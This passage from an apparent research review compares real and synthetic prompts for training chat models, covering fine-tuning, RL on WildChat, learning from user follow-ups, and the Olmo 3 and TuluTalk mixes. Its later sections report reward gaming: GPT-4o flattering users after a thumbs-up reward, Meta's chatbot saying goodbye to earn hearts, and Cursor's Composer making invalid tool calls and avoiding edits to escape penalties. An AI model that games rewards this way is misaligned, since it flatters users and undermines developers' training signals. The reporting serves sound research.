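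The row for model-written questions is the most relevant to prompt sources, because those questions were also generated from documents but without templates from users. FineInstructions beat that dataset by six points on MixEval and won three-quarters of the chat comparisons. It still won 68.7% of them without the judge's filtering, so the filter explains only part of the lead. But many of the other dataset's questions, such as "What club does Helen like?", make sense only beside their document. Training on such questions would prepare a model poorly for a chat test, wherever they came from.

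### How closely generated prompts resemble real ones

A single generated prompt can seem about as realistic as a real one. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a detailed description of a political topic and 20 real prompts from chat logs, and asked for more prompts. Three people then ranked sets of three prompts (one real, one generated and one built from a template) by how likely a person was to have typed them. The average rank was 1.25 for real prompts, 1.26 for generated ones and 1.53 for templated ones. The annotators often disagreed, and political questions are a narrow subject, but the result favours learning from examples, as SynthQuestions does, over filling in templates. Chalkidis also found that most real prompts don't split cleanly into a template and a subject, which fits the trouble Patel and colleagues had with complex templates. However,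 this study used 150 templates, while FineInstructions has millions.

A collection of prompts can differ from what people send even if every prompt in it is plausible. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested this for whole conversations in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They gave 24 models goals taken from real WildChat conversations and had each model play the user. Another model described how each real and simulated user behaved, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions and compared how often each group occurred. On their measure, where 0 means identical behaviour, two sets of real users differed by 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. The closest general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.25 on coding and 0.47 on writing.

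The simulated users came fairly close to real users in what they requested and the background they gave, partly because the researchers had told them the goal. They differed much more in style. In coding conversations, Gemini rarely wrote the terse, businesslike messages that real users send, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users mostly leave out.

Very short queries are also rarer in synthetic search data than in real searches. In a Danish retrieval system described in *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), the median real query had 5.5 words, and only 21% of real queries were well-formed sentences. GPT-5.2's synthetic queries had a median of 19 words. When GPT-3.5 generated keyword queries instead, the median was 6 words, close to the real one, but only 0.2% of them were a single word, compared with 8.8% of real queries.

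SynthQuestions deliberately removes vague prompts. It gives the generator a list of the seven qualities and instructs it to write a query that would challenge the most capable AI. As a result, 45% of its prompts earned all seven points before filtering, roughly ten times the share among real messages. Some prompts are still incomplete. For example, one is a request for a cost-benefit analysis of a cleaning company's basic package, with no information about the package's price or contents.

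Generated prompts also seem to miss the unusual things people write. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe spending a month trying to train models to imitate people using synthetic Reddit comments. Asked to reply to a post about whether politics and social media are ruining your life, a model agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time. Real commenters mocked the post, or argued that ignoring politics is a privilege. Wu and Khatua then measured how probable each kind of comment was under another model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini's comments were about as predictable as Qwen's own, while human comments were less predictable and varied far more. Requests to a chatbot may leave less room for mockery than these comments on posts do. Wu and Khatua suggest using a small amount of real data as seeds, as SynthQuestions does, but they did not try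 it.

These methods preserve the range of topics better, although they change the proportions. Zhu and colleagues found that SynthQuestions covered a wider range of topics than the other synthetic datasets they examined. Its vocabulary was also more varied than theirs, with a score of 77, but less varied than WildChat's, which scored 87. In FineInstructions, 37% of the instructions concern science and 0.25% concern code, compared with 6.7% for code in the WildChat sample. A method that takes its topics from web pages will tend to produce them in similar proportions to those pages.

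### Training the generator on real prompts

Using a chat model as the generator causes some of this loss. The LessWrong post *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes training pretrained models on real WildChat prompts, each paired with a short description. The trained model can then write a prompt to match a new description. One real prompt in the training data begins "Make questions in tagalog about padrino system", the kind of abrupt wording that chat models rarely produce. A judge model rated the trained generators' prompts as real far more often than Claude Haiku 4.5's, even when Haiku had many real examples to copy. The trained generators did worse on coding requests unlike those in WildChat.

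The researchers also gave such a generator, a pretrained model shown many of these pairs, to Petri. Petri is an automated agent that tests a model's behaviour by talking to it. With the generator, a judge mistook Petri's opening message for the real one in 47% of comparisons, up from 23% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. Full conversations became no more realistic, mainly because their subjects looked like tests and their stories developed too neatly. The exact percentages may be unreliable, since Menon's *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* found that the same judge model strongly favours whichever transcript it reads second. The researchers also didn't test whether an assistant learns more from the realistic prompts.

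*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does test this for conversations with simulated users. An assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on human data won 63.9% of comparisons against one trained with a simple role-playing model. Its answers were clearer and more specific than before this training, but its numerical accuracy and code correctness did not change significantly. More realistic users therefore improved the qualities that raise scores on chat benchmarks, and a developer who wanted better mathematics or code would have needed other data.

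## Reinforcement learning on real prompts

In the fine-tuning experiments, another model wrote the answers, and the choice of that model often mattered more than the choice of prompts. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem because the model in training writes its own answers and needs only a score for each. It can also use chat logs as a source of feedback as well as prompts, since a user's next message often shows what was wrong with the last answer.

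### Reasoning before a chat answer

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, took a kind of training that developers had mostly used for mathematics and code and applied it to ordinary chat. As in the original version, the model reasons at length before answering, but a reward model scores the answer instead of a program. For each prompt x, the model writes some reasoning z and then an answer y, and training maximises the average score

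E over x, and over (z, y) ~ π(·|x), of r(y, x)

Here π is the model in training and r is the reward model's score. The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the model learns to reason in ways that lead to better answers. When Bhaskar and colleagues had the reward model score the reasoning as well, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4.

In the main experiment, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B was first fine-tuned to teach it the format, using about 6,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 mix with reasoning and answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was then trained with GRPO for 120 steps on about 7,500 prompts from WildChat-IF, the WildChat requests that GPT-4 selected because they contain constraints. Llama wrote eight answers to each prompt.

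### Three sets of prompts with the same reward model

To test the effect of the prompts, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the RL stage twice, once with prompts from UltraFeedback and once with a random sample of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix. The original run and both repeats started from the same fine-tuned model, so Gemini's influence was the same in each.

| Test | Before RL | WildChat-IF | UltraFeedback | Random Tülu 3 sample |
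|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (−100 to 100) | −1.6 | 38.1 | 35.5 | 22.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 29.7 | 52.3 | 47.3 | 42.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 6.5 | 15.9 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| **Average of the three chat tests** | **11.5** | **35.4** | **32.2** | **25.5** |
| Creative writing | 75.1 | 80.9 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| PopQA | 30.5 | 30.3 | 33.3 | 31.0 |
| IFBench | 17.0 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 61.1 | 61.7 | 50.7 | 59.5 |

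WildChat-IF gave the best chat scores. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to UltraFeedback's prompts being relatively simple and the Tülu 3 mix containing many mathematics and jailbreak prompts. They conclude that harder and chattier prompts help more, and also contrast challenging real-world prompts with simpler synthetic ones.

Their explanation is plausible, but it concerns the prompts' difficulty and topic, and the experiment can't show that using real prompts makes a difference. UltraFeedback includes real prompts from ShareGPT alongside synthetic ones. The random Tülu 3 sample should be about 11% WildChat prompts and more than a third mathematics. WildChat-IF is filtered for prompts with constraints, so it isn't typical of real messages. A better test would compare WildChat-IF with synthetic chat prompts of similar topic and difficulty.

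The Tülu 3 sample may have done worst because its prompts are poorly suited to this kind of reward. A reward model trained on preferences can't reliably identify correct solutions to algebra problems, and the best answer to a jailbreak attempt is often a short refusal. Such prompts would teach a model little about chat, whether they were synthetic or came from real users.

WildChat-IF's lead over UltraFeedback was 5.0 points on AlpacaEval 2's 100-point scale but only 2.6 points on WildBench's 200-point scale. This suggests that WildChat-IF did not have an unfair advantage on WildBench, even though WildBench takes its questions from WildChat.

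Each prompt set has only one result, so the 3-point lead over UltraFeedback is less certain than the 10-point lead over the Tülu 3 sample, which is probably too large to be chance. In a separate test of data size, 2,000 WildChat-IF prompts gave a chat average of 32.1. If the UltraFeedback set was as large as the full WildChat-IF set, choosing better prompts helped as much as using almost four times as much data.

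### The reward model's influence

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of prompts. With WildChat-IF prompts, the chat average was 14.8 with a weaker reward model (ArmoRM), 35.4 with the usual one and 39.0 with a newer version of it. The range was 24 points across reward models, compared with 10 across the three prompt sets. Even the random Tülu 3 sample raised the average by 14 points. The reward model seems to influence chat scores in RL much as the response model does in fine-tuning. RL therefore removes the response model as a confound but makes the reward model a more important one, so a comparison of prompt sets needs to keep the reward model fixed, as this one did.

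A model can also learn quirks that the reward model happens to score highly. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by adding a bonus for any answer that contained the word "absolutely". After 100 training steps, about 96% of answers contained it. Without the bonus, RL on WildChat-IF made answers about 170 words longer. The share that ended by inviting another question rose by 23 percentage points, and the share that included praise for the answer itself, such as "comprehensive", rose by 22 points.

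Some of the chat gain may come from habits like these. In a blind human comparison on 50 WildBench prompts, the trained 8B model beat Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 60% of the time. This suggests the gain is not just an artefact of the automatic judges, but 50 prompts are too few to be sure.

None of the prompt sets improved IFBench scores, and the differences between them are well within the noise. This is surprising for WildChat-IF, whose prompts were chosen for their constraints. Training on it also lowered the IFEval score from 56.0 to 36.4. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which is poor at judging whether an answer obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas". Pyatkin and colleagues got the opposite result when a program supplied the reward. As in the checklist experiment, the scoring method seems to determine whether a model learns to obey the constraints in its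 prompts.

The knowledge scores are harder to interpret. UltraFeedback's 3-point lead on PopQA is too large to be sampling error, since the test has about 14,000 questions. But with WildChat-IF prompts, switching to the newer reward model raised PopQA by about as much, to 33.7, and lowered MMLU-Redux to 47.7. So UltraFeedback's high PopQA and low MMLU-Redux scores may have little to do with what its prompts are about.

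### Chat and mathematics in one run

Several reasoning models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics did badly on chat. The Llama 8B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored −10.2 on WildBench and 23.8 on AlpacaEval 2. But these models differ from those of Bhaskar and colleagues in much more than their prompts, and the pattern has exceptions. OpenThinker2-7B, which the OpenThoughts team built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, scored lower than the Qwen model on WildBench (15.8 against 22.2) but higher on AlpacaEval 2 (47.7 against 37.1).

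An experiment in the paper's appendix gives cleaner evidence. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their fine-tuned Llama for 120 steps of RL on chat prompts, on mathematics problems, or on alternating batches of the two. The reward model scored the chat answers, and mathematics answers earned a reward if correct. They used 8,172 mathematics problems that the fine-tuned models solved between 20% and 80% of the time.

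| Prompts used in RL | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Chat and mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

Training on chat prompts or mathematics problems improved the matching skill, with almost no transfer to the other. Lambert and colleagues described the same pattern, although the mathematics problems here are mostly existing competition problems rather than synthetic ones. The experiment therefore supports matching the training data to the skill, but it doesn't compare real prompts with synthetic ones.

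The mixed run kept nearly 90% of the gain on both MATH-500 and WildBench, but only about 40% of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. It trained on each kind of prompt for only half its steps, so a longer run might recover more of the gain.

RL on chat prompts sometimes raises a mathematics score indirectly. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer without first reasoning. The initial fine-tuning cut its MATH-500 score from 45.2 to 28.8, and RL on WildChat-IF then raised it to 50.6. RL probably restored an ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed, and the model probably learned little new mathematics from the chat prompts.

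### What users write next

Unlike generated prompts, chat logs include what users wrote after reading an answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat. It labeled 26.5% as new attempts at an earlier request, with feedback such as a clarification or a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback.

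Estimates of how much feedback the logs contain depend on how feedback is defined. The figure from Jin and colleagues is about 36% if opening messages, which can't contain feedback, are excluded. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, counted only explicit feedback and found 17% of follow-ups negative and 1% positive. Both found that praise is rare.

Jin and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to turn the logs into preference pairs in two ways. In the first, the model rewrites its answer using the user's next message, and DPO trains on the rewrite as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. The second method works even when the user never replied. A model summarizes the user's preferences from past conversations, such as a liking for statistics. Llama then generates 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the summary picks the best and worst as the pair.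 The researchers call this summary a persona, but it describes a real user, while the personas in Tülu 3 are invented.

Each method had a baseline without the information from the user. One rewrote answers without the follow-up message, and the other scored answers without the summary. OpenAI's o3 compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. The first three columns of scores give win rates from this test.

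| Training | Personalization | Instruction following | Overall | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites without the follow-up | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites with the follow-up | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Rewards without the summary | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Rewards with the summary | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 77.9 |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on the information from users. Rewriting raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points with the follow-up and by 13.8 without it. The summary helped most with personalization, where it added 8.3 points. On AlpacaEval 2, where the model has no information about the user, neither the follow-up nor the summary added a full point after correction for length. Before that correction, the summary raised the win rate by 10 points, so it seems to have mainly made answers longer there.

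The follow-up messages were also a poor match for the answers. Users had written them in reply to ChatGPT, but Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's before training. A complaint that an answer lacked an example might now follow an answer that had one. Real complaints about the model's own answers could well be more useful than this experiment suggests.

The researchers filtered out rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Without this filtering, the overall gain was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Much of the method's success may therefore come from the reward model's preferences rather than the users'.

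Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had mixed results without such a filter. They collected 20,000 WildChat answers that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on each set. Using the complaints raised the MT-Bench score from 5.8 to 6.3 but lowered the WildBench score from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they suggest is that WildBench requests are already detailed and clear, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may stop doing exactly what the user asked. For example, if a user asks for a summary and then wants more detail, the model would learn to write long summaries.

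### Feedback on reasoning

Jin and colleagues also report that learning from feedback raised Llama's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8. These benchmarks cover mathematics, science and general knowledge, and all four scores rose. But the feedback came from simulated users, because no public dataset has real people correcting a chatbot's complex reasoning.

To simulate user feedback, the researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions to MATH problems in which human annotators had marked the faulty steps, and generated messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". These messages are targeted synthetic data based on expert labels. The experiment shows that a model can learn from being told where its mistake is, but not that ordinary users would give such feedback often or accurately enough.

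### Learning from a reply without a reward model

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use follow-ups more directly. Their method takes the answer in the log and measures how the probability of each token changes when the model also sees the user's next message:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before it, x is the conversation so far and o is the user's next message. Training makes a token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. In one example, a user demands a plain yes or no to whether water is wet, and complains when the assistant answers with a full sentence. Once the model has seen the complaint, it gives a lower probability to the words after "YES", so training discourages them. If the user changes the subject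 instead, the probabilities hardly move, so the model learns almost nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback* (2024), a subset of WildChat chosen because it contains user feedback, and on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
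| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small, and any one of them could be noise. But all four models trained on the selected conversations improved on both AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, and Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. The training used no reward model or stronger response model, so this is better evidence than the rewriting experiment that the conversations themselves contain something useful.

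The chatbot's answers in these logs are much less useful than the users' messages. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers, which came from old versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9. So a newer model can learn from users' reactions to answers even when the answers are worse than its own.

### When approval rewards flattery

People often like to be agreed with, so a model that learns from their approval may learn to flatter them. This happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

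OpenAI believes the update weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the ratings may not be the only cause. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its tests before launch didn't catch the problem, partly because the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

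Meta ran a more controlled experiment on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers users would give a heart. They combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and varied only the weight of the heart reward.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
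|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship advice and companionship. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. In this case, live use made the model more popular with users but its answers less helpful, at least according to a reward model trained on expert judgments.

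Training on user approval can also weaken safety. Liu and colleagues noticed that users often praised a chatbot for complying with inappropriate requests, and Peng and colleagues found that users complained about justified refusals. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such complaints among about 186,000 training examples for a reward model. The corrections raised how often the model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. So few examples presumably had such a large effect because refusals are rare in the data and many users who got one complained.

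This objection applies less to corrections than to hearts and thumbs. A correction such as "I said YES or NO only" identifies a specific fault that flattery wouldn't fix, while a heart shows only that the user was pleased. But a user can also insist on a false claim, and a rewrite that accepts it would teach the model to give in. The objection applies more strongly to rewards based on a summary of the user's preferences, since the user may prefer agreement. Jin and colleagues' personalization test might not catch this, because the judge also checks whether answers fit the user's preferences.

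### Training on a product in use

By 2026, at least one company, the code editor maker Cursor, was continuously training its coding model, Composer, in this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the current model's answers. This avoids the mismatch in the WildChat experiments, where users were replying to a different chatbot from the one being trained.

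In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often with this training, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints. Flattery is less likely to explain why more edits stayed, because users have a practical reason to remove code that doesn't work.

Training on real use improved coding here, a skill for which Tülu 3 relied on targeted prompts. WildChat improved coding little in the Tülu 3 ablation, but only about 7% of its conversations concern code, whereas nearly all of Cursor's users are there to program. Real prompts can therefore target a skill too, if they come from a product that people use for it. Jackson and colleagues still train Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. They argue that the user is the hardest part to simulate and that live use adds real users,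 but they don't compare live training with an equal amount of extra simulated training.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. At first, the pipeline discarded any example with an invalid tool call (a badly formed request to read a file or run a command), so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. When the team noticed that the model was making far fewer edits, they changed the reward.

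## How recent open models combine the two: Olmo 3 and TuluTalk

Few developers have a stream of live users like Cursor's. Most developers who publish their recipes mix logged queries with generated prompts and choose how much of each to include. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released all the prompts in their mix for *Olmo 3*. The Allen Institute for AI made both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and Olmo 3 reuses much of the Tülu 3 data. Comparing the two mixes therefore shows what the developers kept, dropped and added after another year of experiments.

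The Olmo 3 models have 7 or 32 billion parameters and come in two main versions. Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before answering, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly.

### The Olmo 3 Instruct mix

| Purpose | Where the prompts come from | SFT | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | WildChat | 302,406 | 30,248 |
| General chat | OpenAssistant, written by volunteers | 7,132 | 493 |
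| Precise instruction following | Existing prompts with added constraints | 136,833 | 35,057 |
| Precise instruction following | Persona prompts | – | 6,667 |
| Mathematics | Persona prompts from Tülu 3 | 219,937 | 21,764 |
| Mathematics | OpenMathInstruct 2 | 50,000 | 5,325 |
| Coding | Persona prompts from Tülu 3 | 34,999 | 4,598 |
| Coding | Other collections | 293,615 | 37,049 |
| Reasoning | Logic puzzles and other checkable problems | 470,454 | – |
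| Tool use | Mostly generated | 227,579 | – |
| Safety | Three collections | 110,295 | 26,671 |
| Science | Two collections | 103,825 | 35,008 |
| Other languages | Aya, written by volunteers | 99,987 | 6,523 |
| Longer conversations | Tülu 3 prompts that a model extended | – | 10,000 |
| Other | Mostly Flan and UltraFeedback | 95,050 | 40,519 |
| **Total** | | **2,152,112** | **259,922** |

WildChat supplies 14% of the SFT prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, compared with 11% for Tülu 3. The Olmo 3 Think mix is slightly larger, but less than 4% of it comes from WildChat (83,054 prompts for the 7B model). This difference fits the models' purposes, since Ettinger and colleagues designed Instruct for everyday requests, such as seeking advice or recalling information, which they say may not need extensive reasoning.

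Nearly all the persona mathematics prompts remain, although they had added little in the Tülu 3 ablation. The prompts for precise instruction following changed much more. Tülu 3 relied on persona prompts for this skill, whereas for Olmo 3 Instruct the developers took prompts from the Tülu 3 mix and added the kinds of constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had collected. Since the Tülu 3 mix includes WildChat, some of these prompts are probably part real and part generated. For example, a user might have asked for a packing list, and the pipeline might have added "use exactly four bullet points".

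Ettinger and colleagues added a new category of data, tool use, with roughly 229,000 examples. Of these, 200,000 are entirely simulated, with a model writing the user's request, the assistant's messages and the tools' output. In the rest, an agent used real tools to search the web or scientific papers. The simulated examples cover 42,600 different functions, while those with real tools cover only 11. Some of the web questions came from people who had agreed to the release of their prompts, but WildChat could not have supplied the tool-use examples, because its users were talking to a chatbot without these tools.

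The developers also replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. This change may affect chat performance as much as the extra WildChat prompts do, because the choice of response model strongly affected chat scores in WildChat-50M.

### Cleaning the real prompts

Filtering removed a much larger share of the real prompts than of the generated ones. For the Think mix, Ettinger and colleagues started with 74,997 WildChat prompts that Tülu 3 had not used, and kept 36,417. Most of the others were removed in a step that uses the dataset's labels to filter out unsafe text. The researchers kept 80% of the WildChat prompts that Tülu 3 had already used, and more than 99% of the generated persona prompts for instruction following.

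They also removed or reduced topics that were not useful for a text-only assistant, such as image requests and excess simple greetings. They report that this improved the model's behaviour, which they judged using hand-made test questions rather than a benchmark.

Role-play caused a different problem when the developers collected chat prompts for RL. In an intermediate set of 57,819 prompts, the name Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, and Monika, Sayori and Yuri about a thousand times each. All four are characters in the same video game. The developers then kept at most ten prompts per character.

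For preference tuning, they capped WildChat at 35% of the prompts early on, explaining in a footnote, "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." The cap was thus a matter of taste. WildChat makes up only 12% of the final preference mix.

### Adding one source to a small mix

To choose the SFT mix, Ettinger and colleagues began with 100,000 examples from an earlier general mix. For each kind of data, they added at most 100,000 examples to this base and trained the older OLMo 2 model on the result. Adding a source to a small mix makes its effect easier to see than removing it from a finished mix, as Tülu 3's developers had done, because similar data left in the finished mix could make up for the loss.

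| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval+ | Average of 8 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 5.8 | 61.7 | 30.1 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 29.0 |
| Base + WildChat | 19.2 | 59.7 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 23.2 | 30.9 |
| Base + precise instructions | 5.5 | 74.1 | 42.2 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 30.7 |
| Base + mathematics | 5.4 | 54.0 | 39.7 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 29.3 |
| Base + code | 5.8 | 57.3 | 28.2 | 6.9 | 26.8 | 28.7 |

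These results closely match the Tülu 3 claim. WildChat more than tripled the chat score, while none of the other additions raised it by more than a point. WildChat had little effect on the other scores, so the chat gain accounts for nearly all of its effect on the average. Each targeted source raised the score on the test for its own skill.

The chat gain may be inflated, however. Olmo 3's version of AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. If this experiment used the updated WildChat answers, GPT-4.1 both wrote the training answers and graded the results. Like the Tülu 3 ablation, the experiment has no run with general synthetic chat for comparison.

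The instruction-following data raised the GSM8K score by 12 points, more than the mathematics data did, probably because the instruction-following prompts also include mathematics problems. The developers made them by adding constraints to prompts from the Tülu 3 mix, more than a third of which are mathematics problems.

A second set of runs, for the Think model, gives weaker support to the idea that real queries and synthetic prompts improve different skills. The base mix in these runs was 100,000 OpenThoughts examples with long reasoning about mathematics, code and science.

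| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems only | 19.0 | 35.7 | 52.4 | 74.6 |
| + WildChat and OpenAssistant | 38.5 | 48.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| + persona prompts with constraints | 34.2 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 74.5 |
| + safety prompts | 33.0 | 40.9 | 53.8 | 74.2 |

The persona prompts, which target precise instruction following, improved chat more than three-quarters as much as the mostly real prompts did. Even the safety prompts helped nearly as much. A model trained only on technical problems probably needs practice with ordinary requests of almost any kind. The base mix in the first experiment already contained such requests, so adding constraints did not improve chat there.

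WildChat still gave the highest chat score, 4 points above the persona prompts. That lead is larger than the usual variation between evaluations (Ettinger and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.2 for AlpacaEval), but each mix seems to have had only one training run, and different models wrote the two sets of answers.

Ettinger and colleagues found that each dataset generally helped on at least one test, so they included at least part of each. They did not derive the final proportions from these scores.

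### Prompts for preference tuning and RL

The Tülu 3 team left persona mathematics and coding prompts out of preference tuning because pairs built on them did not help. Olmo 3 uses these prompts again, but with a different kind of pair. For many prompts, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 writes the chosen response and the 0.6-billion-parameter version writes the rejected one, without a judge. For the others, GPT-4.1 rates four responses, two of them deliberately taken from weak models. An earlier attempt with mostly strong models failed, probably because the better and worse responses were too similar.

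They tested the prompts with samples of about 100,000 pairs. The base sample drew almost evenly from all the prompts, apart from the cap on WildChat. In the last two rows of the table, half the prompts come from that sample and half from a single domain.

| Prompts used for the pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MATH | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 29.8 | 82.1 | 56.2 | 70.0 |
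| Base sample | 45.4 | 79.3 | 67.3 | 68.5 |
| Without chat | 39.3 | 76.3 | 67.6 | 59.3 |
| Without instruction following | 34.8 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 48.3 |
| Without mathematics | 42.9 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| Half code | 36.3 | 76.0 | 65.9 | 51.7 |
| Half chat | 44.7 | 76.9 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

At this stage, a prompt's topic barely predicts which skill it improves. Removing the mathematics prompts left the MATH score unchanged. Removing the instruction-following prompts hurt chat performance more than removing the chat prompts did, and adding code prompts lowered the coding score by 17 points.

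One explanation is that every pair, whatever its subject, trains the model to do much the same thing: write more like a large model and less like a small one. That would explain the MATH result, but not the collapse in coding. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the best proportions are hard to find systematically. They made nine candidate mixes by hand, guided by these runs and their intuition, and chose the one that scored best.

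For RL, Olmo 3 Instruct uses 171,950 prompts: 64,000 mathematics problems, 38,000 prompts with checkable constraints, 20,000 coding tasks and 49,950 general questions, 18,761 of which come from WildChat-4.8M. Programs check the responses to the first three kinds, and a judge model scores the responses to the general questions, sometimes against a reference answer. The persona mathematics prompts are again left out, since the mathematics problems now come from published collections with known answers.

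The general questions protect chat quality. When Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on constraints alone, AlpacaEval 2 fell as IFEval rose, as it had for Pyatkin and colleagues. With the full mix, IFEval improved by a similar amount and AlpacaEval 2 stayed high. However, extending RL for the 32B Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 74.2 to 69.1, while raising IFBench from 47.6 to 68.1.

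### TuluTalk: choosing prompts by task and quality

Whereas Olmo 3's developers adjusted whole datasets, Djuhera and colleagues labelled every example in two existing mixes and chose which to keep. The mixes were the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix and SmolTalk, about 1.04 million examples that a team at Hugging Face assembled for its small SmolLM2 models. SmolTalk's general conversations come from Magpie. A Qwen model generated its examples of summarizing, rewriting and obeying constraints, and public collections supplied mathematics, code and long documents. Djuhera and colleagues mention no chatbot logs among SmolTalk's sources, so the two mixes also allow a rough comparison between one with some real queries and one without.

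Llama 3.3 70B Instruct assigned each example to one of 12 task categories and rated the prompt from "very poor" to "excellent". It scored responses in multi-turn conversations from 0 to 5, while single exchanges received a numerical reward score.

| | Tülu 3 mix | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
| Coding | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | about 10% | about 30% |
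| Conversations with more than one exchange | 5% | 70% |

The mix with no apparent chatbot logs therefore has far more conversation. These labels describe whole mixes, but they allow a rough guess about the real user queries in Tülu 3. WildChat makes up 11% of the mix, and Zhao and colleagues classed about 62% of a WildChat sample as general assistance or creative writing. If the categories roughly match, WildChat could supply well over half of Tülu 3's conversational tasks. It probably also supplies most of the longer conversations, since the persona prompts are single requests.

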